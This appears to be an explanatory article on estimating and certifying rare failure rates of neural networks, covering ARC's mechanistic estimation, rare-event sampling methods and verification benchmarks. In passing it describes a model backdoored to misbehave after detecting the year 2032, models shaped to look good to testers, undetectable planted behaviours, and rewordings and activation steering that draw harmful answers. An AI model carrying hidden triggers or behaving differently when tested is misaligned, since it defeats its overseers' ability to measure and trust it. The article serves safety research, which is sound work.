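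The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each additional number in the input multiplies the total by 64. Suppose the weights show that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof could then check for each pair of numbers that the larger one gets enough attention, and for each single number that the copying works. This takes only a few thousand checks, though the proof must also bound how much the other numbers can interfere.

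Similarly, the output y of the two-input network always equals the largest of 0, x1 + |x2| and 2·x1. None of these exceeds 2 on the square, so y is at most 2, and the proof needs no branching on the ReLUs.

Trained weights are rarely this simple. Suppose training had produced h2 = ReLU(1.01·x1 − x2). The simple formula would then be wrong by up to 0.01. A proof of "y is at most 1.5" using the formula would have to count every point where it gives more than 1.49 as a possible failure, and the share proved safe would drop from 85.9% to 85.6%.

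Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds on its performance. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors", which are deviations, like the extra 0.01, that follow no pattern a short proof could use. A proof has to allow for all of them being in the worst direction, and these allowances build up through the network. If this is already a serious obstacle in small transformers, it could make the bounds worthless in large ones. In practice many of these deviations probably cancel, so an estimate that treated them as random might be much closer to the true accuracy, but it would not be a proof.

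## Estimating failure rates from the weights

Small irregularities in a network's weights tend to cancel out, but a proof cannot take advantage of this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping advanced AI under human control, wants to use the cancellation. Its researchers give up formal certainty and instead deduce an estimate from the weights, treating whatever shows no structure as random.

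Researchers who estimate failure rates from the weights do not want to rely on random testing, because the failures they worry about are too rare for it to find reliably. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of an AI model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would reveal this only if some of the inputs happened to look as if they came from 2032.

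The plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average value over model inputs drawn from a distribution D is the model's failure probability. If developers could calculate this average with little compute, they could train the model to lower it.

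### Deducing an average instead of extrapolating it

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a program with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the program outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tests. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it counts a 1 for each tested input and keeps the original estimate of 0 for the rest.

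This estimate looks unreasonable, and it is badly wrong if the program always returns 1. But ARC believes that there is a short explanation for why such a program always returns 1, and the estimator should revise its answer once it is given that explanation. Sampling shows only that an explanation must exist, not what it is.

Understanding a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its failure rate. Suppose the catastrophe detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The failure probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the detector's output would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together,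 the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The explanation does not have to make sense to a person, because only an algorithm has to use it. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. In this respect the approach is more ambitious than the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, who worked out by hand what their small transformers were doing.

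### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling. A first version of this "matching sampling principle" concerns a network with weights θ and an explanation π, which may be at most a constant factor longer than θ. For every tolerance ε, an estimator that reads θ and π should meet three conditions:

1. Its run time is at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
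2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

A sampler meets the first two conditions with 1/ε² random inputs, because the expected squared error of an average over N samples is the variance divided by N.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into two parts, c and x. The estimator must estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the second condition applies to the squared error averaged over c. Each c gives a different question about the network. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ questions, so a short π cannot list the answers and has to describe something that helps answer most of them.

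An example shows why this might be possible. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large cannot be an accident, so something in the circuit must cause it. Several parts of the circuit might share inputs, which π can record. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case π only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination, which takes less computation than sampling.

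The second case also shows why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. With time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half the combinations and guess that the rest split evenly, which is only slightly better than a random sample. ARC hopes that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure.

In a second version of the principle, an algorithm builds π while the network trains, in at most a constant multiple of the training time, because an explanation is useful only if it can be found. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers doubling the training time acceptable if it avoids a catastrophe. Waiting until training is over could also make π impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would reveal.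 If a network were scrambled this way, analyzing its final weights would not reveal its structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes avoiding this problem by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it appears.

### The two-input network again

A mechanistic estimate for the two-input network takes only a few lines. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, instead of points drawn evenly from the square. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU(z) for a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s/√(2π), so h1 and h2 each average √2/√(2π) = 1/√π. Hence the mean of y is

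2/√π ≈ 1.13.

This is exact and requires no runs of the network. Sampling would take about 13,600 runs to reach a standard error of 0.01.

The calculation is exact because the network has only one hidden layer. Each ReLU in that layer receives a weighted sum of normal variables, which is itself normal, but the ReLU's output is not. Suppose we feed y into one more ReLU. Since y is never negative, its mean stays at 1.13. But an estimator that keeps only the mean and variance of y (1.13 and 1.36) and approximates y as normal assigns 17% of the probability to values below zero. The extra ReLU would raise those values to zero, so the estimated mean rises to 1.23.

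The real distribution of y is lopsided. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time and has a long tail on the right. Cumulants describe such shapes. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean and the second is its variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and for a normal distribution it and all higher cumulants are zero. For a ReLU whose input has mean μ, variance σ² and third cumulant κ₃, the leading correction to the mean is

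−κ₃·μ·p(0)/(6σ²),

where p(0) is the height of the matching bell curve at zero. For y, κ₃ is 1.85 and the correction is −0.05. That brings the estimate down to 1.18 and removes about half of the error.

### Cumulant propagation

This method works much better for wide networks than for the example. A unit in a wide layer adds up hundreds of values, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is usually close to normal, so a few cumulants describe it well. ARC introduced the basic idea, cumulant propagation, in 2022. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed it into an algorithm for fully connected networks with random weights.

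The user chooses the highest order of cumulant to track, K. For K = 2, the algorithm keeps a list of means μ and a table Σ of variances and covariances, and works through the network as follows:

1. Start from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. At each set of weights W, replace μ by Wμ and Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each ReLU, calculate the new mean and variance as if the input were normal. For each pair of different units, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is on and the probability that the second is on.
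4. After the last layer, return the mean.

Larger values of K add cumulants that link three or more units. The ReLU step then uses a series of polynomials, and the algorithm keeps only the terms that matter most.

In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, so the terms that the algorithm drops become negligible as n grows. But a unit's variance does not shrink with n, and neither does the error from approximating it crudely, so the algorithm handles such terms separately. For odd K, it also tracks one extra total from the next order up. When Wu and colleagues removed these two adjustments, widening the network no longer reduced the error, and the method performed worse than sampling.

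With the adjustments, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Sampling reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs and each run takes about n² operations. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², which is lower by a factor of n, the width. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, so it excludes ReLU. It also requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

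### Tests on random networks

The experiments did use ReLUs, and they agreed with the predicted effect of width. Wu and colleagues built networks with 256 units per layer and checked each estimate against an average over 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and in some cases their versions matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling.

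Computation here means arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. This slowness is an engineering problem and is probably temporary.

The results on rare events matter more for verification. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They gave every method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, or about two in a million, and it was more accurate than the other methods until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times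 smaller. For even smaller probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Part of this advantage comes from extrapolation, which a sampler can also do. The second-best method estimated the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input from samples, then calculated the tail from those. It did worse than propagation because sampling estimates the third cumulant less accurately.

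### Rare outputs of small language models

Sampling did better in an earlier study of trained networks, in which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in small language models (transformers with one to four layers). One of their methods, activation extrapolation, fits a simple distribution to values inside the model and estimates the rare output's probability from the tail of that distribution. The other, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the rare output more common than it is under the original input distribution D. Each input x that produces the output counts as D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, to correct for sampling from Q.

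Importance sampling did best. It can use the weights to choose which inputs to sample, but it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense because it still assumes that the sampled inputs represent the rest. Its weakness is that the search for Q can miss the inputs that trigger a failure. The estimate will then be far too low, and nothing in the sample will show it. A model that fails only when its input suggests the year is 2032 could cause this problem.

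### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on the algorithms for random networks. Entrants wrote programs that take a network's weights and estimate the average output of each unit in the final layer. The rules on the AIcrowd challenge page allowed any method, including sampling. An entry's score was its mean squared error times the share of the computing budget it used, which counted as at least one half, and the lowest score won. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

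By contrast, the best methods in Phase 1, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

Depth was the main reason. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports one entrant's measurements of this effect. With K = 3, the error of the organisers' method grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 with successive doublings of the depth, and the method was unstable at 32 layers. With K = 4, it ran out of memory at 32 layers even with 122 gigabytes. Another entrant found that a simpler version, which tracks only means and variances, had about 40 times the error of plain sampling.

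Several of the strongest published entries replaced random inputs with 66,048 directions spread as evenly as possible. ARC admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and whether these entries qualify depends on which of its tests is applied. They might pass its rough test, which is whether a method avoids random sampling, because the directions are not random. They fail its stricter rule because they run the network on some inputs and generalize from those to the rest.

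Mechanistic methods still contributed. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an updated survey that a contestant compiled with the help of a language model, describes two entries from a group called Team Puffi. One ran the network on the evenly spread directions and corrected the result with a mechanistic estimate for layer 9. This correction cut the final error by 17.6%. The other entry, which was fully mechanistic, had about half the error of ARC's method with K = 4 and used roughly 1/200 of the compute, but its error was nearly eight times that of the evenly spread directions.

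The survey covers only methods that entrants published, and most of the top entrants published nothing. The two entries with the most extreme scores, which no published technique could explain, disappeared from the leaderboard in the final rescoring. The incomplete record fits the organisers' own account. It shows that no published mechanistic method could compete at this depth, but it does not refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithm rather than the best one people would find in a few weeks.

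For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units each, to give cumulant propagation a better chance. This cuts L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the successful tests with four layers of 256 units. If the conjecture about depth is right, the error with K = 2 should fall by a factor of about 64, while the budget still allows about 65,000 runs of the network, as in Phase 1. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early entry that blended 75% covariance propagation with 25% sampling and scored 25% better than its baseline on the public test networks. The final ranking would show whether the change was enough to put mechanistic methods ahead. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due on 15 November.

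### From random weights to trained ones

The failure rate of a random network has little practical use in itself, but ARC treats random networks as the base case of an argument by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, which nobody has developed yet, would update the estimated failure rate as training changes the weights.

Cumulant propagation does not carry over to trained networks. It works on wide random networks because their low-order cumulants capture nearly everything. Training can make a particular combination of many units important, and an algorithm that drops high-order cumulants will miss it. ARC suspects that some form of advice, updated at every training step, could identify which combinations the estimator should track. In 2025 its researchers reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer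 of weights is trained, but they had not finished even that case. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

The theorems assume normally distributed inputs, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because, unlike a model, which training may have shaped to look good to its testers, the inputs have not been shaped that way. It has done little detailed work on this problem so far.

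The lack of a guarantee is more serious for anyone who wants a certificate. The theorem bounds the squared error on average over random weights, so the error is small for most random networks. But it gives no limit for any particular network, and a trained network is not a random draw. With the same computation, a tester could run 5,695 random inputs and, if none failed, conclude with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.08%, whatever the weights are. A mechanistic estimate of two in a million is much more informative if it is right, but it comes with no p or δ to rely on. At present, mechanistic estimation is better suited to comparing or training models than to certifying one.

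Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the agenda in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

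## Whether a small failure probability is safe enough

A bound of one failure in a million inputs allows 1,000 failures a day in a system that people use a billion times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. Few people would mind if a photo app mislabeled 1,000 pictures a day, but it would be unacceptable for a chatbot to give out 1,000 working recipes for a nerve agent.

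Critics of probabilistic guarantees argue that failures too rare to measure in tests can still happen in use, that the inputs a network receives in use can differ from the tested ones, and that an attacker can deliberately search for failures.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before neural networks. The best-known requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

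In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether software has only a one in a billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure of such software is about ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing once. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that test budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

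Fixing bugs during testing does not save enough time. In one cited experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each further fix divides the rate by about four, but each remaining bug also takes longer to show up. At ten inputs a second, it would take about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug, the last one that must be fixed. For five other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

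Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is t/(t + s). This probability is one half when s equals t, so an even chance of running for another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. They also considered other evidence that could justify a more confident starting point, but found it weak too. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, the same reasoning gives the next project a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

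This argument only partly applies to neural networks because testers can run them much faster than they run in use. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. An ACAS Xu network needs about 26,000 arithmetic operations per run, so a graphics processor that performs ten trillion a second could run it nearly 400 million times a second. At ten inputs a second in flight, one failure per billion hours is about three failures per 10¹⁴ inputs. By the zero-failure bound, about five days of runs on that processor without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this.

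Choosing the inputs would be harder. The certificate would hold only if the tested encounters matched real ones so closely that no overlooked type made up even three in 10¹⁴ real encounters, and nobody knows air traffic well enough to ensure that. Large language models have this problem too, along with a more practical one, since each test requires the model to write an answer and a person or another model to judge it.

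### Reaching rare failures with fewer runs

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to neural networks. It needs a score that shows how close each input comes to violating the property, and it works as follows:

1. Draw inputs from D and set a level that the highest-scoring tenth of them exceed.
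2. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until the sample is back to full size.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps that respect D, undoing any step that takes its score below the level.
4. Set a higher level that a tenth of the new sample exceed, and repeat until the level reaches the point of failure.
5. Multiply the shares from all the levels.

On the two-input network, y itself can serve as the score for the property "y is at most 1.99". About a tenth of the square has y above 1.63, a tenth of that part has y above 1.96, and a quarter of that smaller part has y above 1.99. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 gives 0.25%, the true failure probability. A failure rate of one in a billion would take nine levels. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used, each level takes about ten million runs, so the method is worth using only when failures are very rare.

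One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties that exhaustive verifiers had already proved true or false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172 false properties, usually in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took three minutes per property, and even with ten billion samples it missed eight. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

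Splitting relies on the score to guide samples towards failures. The estimate is unbiased only if the samples at each level are drawn exactly from the inputs scoring above that level, and small random steps may never reach a separate group of failures. If some failures occur only when a particular pattern appears in the image, and near matches don't raise the score, the samples will move towards other failures or find none. When splitting finds no failure, it returns an estimate of zero, which is weaker than a certificate because no δ bounds the chance that the estimate is wrong.

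Splitting also works on language models whose weights are secret. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how often models write extremely long answers, with as few as 200 queries. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To get a precise distribution of prompts, they used another model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of words. Changing which model supplied the vocabulary changed the probabilities, which Eshra and colleagues say are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

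Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes failures common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) built Q for school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In each round, they sampled problems and shifted Q towards the values shared by those the model got wrong. This works when errors are concentrated on particular values. On one type of problem, the fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model.

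Measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly ten million ordinary samples. In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. They could also distinguish two models with error rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on one type of problem. But Q is adjusted using only the failures observed, so it stays the same after a round with none, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too scarce.

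A model that chooses its words at random can also fail on a prompt that it usually answers safely. To estimate how often this happens, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjust the internal activations of a copy of the model so that it refuses less. They sample answers from this unsafe copy and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm reliably.

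The unsafe copy must also fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates become unstable when the copy rarely produces a failure that matters for the original. Suppose half of a model's failure probability comes from one kind of answer, and the copy produces that kind of answer about once in a million samples. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate will be about half the true value. If one does appear, its weight will be so large that the estimate will be far too high.

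### Extrapolating from near misses

Tests that find no failures can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, which may be small but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and look at the ten queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line and extends it to much rarer queries.

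For example, suppose one query in 100 scores above −1.5 (p ≈ 1%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1 (p ≈ 7%). Extending the line gives one in 10,000 above −0.5 (p ≈ 19%) and one in 100,000 above 0 (p ≈ 37%). So a developer who tests 1,000 queries and finds none that produces the behaviour more than about 7% of the time can expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that produces it more than a third of the time.

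Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across their misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case accurately, but they had only about twice as many unseen queries as evaluated ones, and both sets were rewordings of the same requests.

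*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper attributes such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the observed scores and that the test set includes every kind of query that causes the worst failures.

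The second assumption can easily fail. If one query in 10,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, there is a 90% chance that a test set of 1,000 will contain none while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. The line then describes only the other queries. The extrapolation was also never tested beyond three orders of magnitude. With a test set of a million queries, a deployment that handles a billion a day would reach that limit in one day.

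All of these methods need fewer runs because they make assumptions about failures that nobody has seen. Splitting assumes that the score leads to those failures, importance sampling assumes that Q covers them, and extrapolation assumes that they continue a trend. Plain random testing needs none of these assumptions, so its guarantee is firmer, but it can't cover events as rare.

### When the inputs change

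A certificate for one distribution can carry over to another if the two are close enough in the right sense. Let F be the set of inputs on which the network fails. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as it was in testing, then adding up the probabilities of all the inputs in F gives

P(F in use) ≤ r × P(F in testing).

The bound can be exact, as it is for the two-input network. Restricting x1 to between 0.9 and 1 makes each point in that strip 20 times as likely, which is why the failure rate of "y is at most 1.99" rose from 0.25% to 5% in the first section. But if x1 is always exactly 1, the network fails every time, and no r exists because the right-hand edge had zero probability in testing.

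For real inputs, r is often infinite because people send chatbots messages that no test distribution would generate. Even a finite r can be huge. If a prompt has 100 independent features, each up to 10% more likely in use than in testing, r can be as high as 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

The failure probability can sometimes be bounded even when no r limits how many times more likely an input can become. Suppose the test inputs are normally distributed and the failure probability is one in a million. If the inputs in use shift by one standard deviation in some direction, some inputs become arbitrarily many times more likely. But by the half-space argument behind randomized smoothing, the failure probability can rise to at most Φ(−3.75), or about 87 in a million. A shift of two standard deviations could raise it to about 3,000 in a million. To use this bound, the tester has to know how large the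 shift is.

Two input distributions can be similar on average and still have very different failure rates. If one input in 10,000 is replaced by a new kind that always causes a failure, the distributions remain almost identical, but a failure rate of one in a million rises to about 101 in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum proved a similar result for worst-case forecasts. Two common measures of the difference between distributions can be arbitrarily small while the worst scores in a large enough deployment are far apart. A limit on how much more common high-risk inputs become does help. If they become at most ten times as common, a developer can allow for the change by forecasting for a deployment ten times as large.

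Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 0.00001% probability of answering "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" harmfully. The estimate was 28% when the request was for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". This was the worst of the 25 versions, but a popular chatbot will receive far more than 25 versions of many requests.

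Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in ordinary software in 1993. They wrote that a program's reliability differs from one user to the next, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Developers can reduce the problem by sampling from recent use and repeating the tests as use changes, but a certificate based on last month's prompts still depends on the assumption that this month's are similar.

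### When someone is looking for failures

Even an unskilled attacker can find a rare failure by trying many inputs. If one random input in a million causes a failure, the attacker will find one after a million random attempts on average. With a language model, the attacker may only have to repeat the same question. When Angell and colleagues took the single most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

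A skilled attacker can start from a normal input and look for a failure nearby. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows how near one has to be. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables and a set of them has probability Φ(a), then the inputs within distance t of that set have probability at least

Φ(a + t).

Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and a fraction Φ(a) of them fail, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Then at least a fraction Φ(a + t) of inputs lie within distance t of a failure, with equality when the failures form a half-space. A failure probability of one in a million is about Φ(−4.75), so at least half of all inputs lie within 4.75 of a failure, and at least 99% lie within 7.1.

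These distances are short in high dimensions. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, and a typical input of that size drawn from a standard normal distribution has length √3,072, or about 55. A change of length 4.75, spread evenly, moves each value by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Making failures rarer increases the distance only slightly, to 6.0 at one in a billion and 7.0 at one in a trillion.

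The inequality applies to Gaussian noise added to a photograph, with all distances multiplied by the noise level σ, but not directly to natural photographs, which are not normally distributed. It proves only that a nearby failure exists, and that failure may be hard to find. But attacks that follow a network's gradients often find such failures, so a defender cannot count on them staying hidden.

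For a single image, robustness to random noise does not reliably predict robustness to attack. Baluta and colleagues compared two classifiers, and the one that failed more often under noise had its nearest failure further from the image.

Webb and colleagues studied how robustness to random changes relates to robustness to worst-case changes in a classifier of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, the network withstood nearly all random changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, although attackers can usually fool ordinary digit classifiers with changes of that size. When the researchers trained the network to resist worst-case changes of up to 0.1, it got better at withstanding random changes of up to 0.2, but its robustness to random changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. The two kinds of robustness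 are clearly related, but measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. Randomized smoothing does turn results on random noise into a guarantee against attackers, but only for the smoothed classifier.

The developer can also be the attacker. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant behaviours in it that no efficient tester could find by querying it.

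### The case against demanding a proof

Worst-case requirements also have defects. Webb and colleagues argue that full verification is neither necessary nor realistic for many applications, and perhaps most. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes a mistake, so an exhaustive verifier would reject every candidate. The manufacturer would still need to know which candidate fails least often and whether its failure rate is low enough for road use. They accept that the nearest counterexample may matter more than the failure rate when there is an effective attacker, but rain and glare are a greater danger to most drivers than attackers are.

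The isoperimetric inequality also supports this side. If a classifier gets 1% of normally distributed inputs wrong, at most half of all inputs can be more than 2.33 standard deviations from a mistake. Requiring most inputs to be further away than that would rule out every classifier with a 1% error rate, including ones that are safe in use. A classifier can meet such a requirement only by making fewer mistakes, and the error rate it needs falls rapidly as the distance grows, to below one in 10²³ at 10 standard deviations.

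Proofs can also cover much less than they seem to. A proof of local robustness at 0.1 per pixel applies only to one image and to images that differ from it by at most 0.1 in every pixel. A new handwritten digit almost always differs from every verified image by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel, so the proofs don't apply to it. They don't cover attacks that rotate the digit or put a sticker over part of it either.

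Researchers therefore report certified accuracy over many test images, and readers take it as evidence about images in general. That inference is statistical. It assumes that the test images are a fair sample of those the classifier will receive, which is the same assumption that critics object to in random testing. Proofs about ACAS Xu avoid this assumption because they cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed, but few networks have inputs simple enough for such proofs.

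A proof does not automatically meet the standard of one failure in a billion either. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that proofs can contain errors, and that if a proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be anything. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a bug in the verifier produced a false proof. Then the proof cannot by itself justify believing that the chance of failure is one in a billion, though it may still be excellent evidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that in 1993 no problem yet qualified.

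## How far each approach reaches on large models

The annual verification competition is the best available measure of how large a network exhaustive verifiers can handle. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%) within the time limits, Vibecheck settled 3,108, and PyRAT settled 2,679. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG16. The ACAS Xu networks had 13,000.

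These totals depend heavily on the choice of problems. One group, about small sentence classifiers, contains 1,080 of the 3,373 problems. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91% and PyRAT's falls from 79% to 71%. Another group has 60 problems about six image classifiers. α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of 60,000 such problems in an earlier run with 1,000 seconds per problem. But 36 of the 60 chosen for the competition came from those that had taken over 100 seconds or timed out in that run, and α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60 in the competition.

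### Why parameter counts mislead

The competition's results show little connection between the size of a network and the difficulty of verifying it.

| Problems | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
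| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,047 of 1,080 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | under 30 seconds | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The number of uncertain ReLUs matters more. A ReLU is uncertain if its input is positive at some points of the region and negative at others. In the two-input network, both ReLUs are on everywhere in a box that reaches 0.1 in each direction from (0.5, 0), so y is 2·x1 and the verifier has nothing to split. In a box of the same size around (0, 0), both are uncertain.

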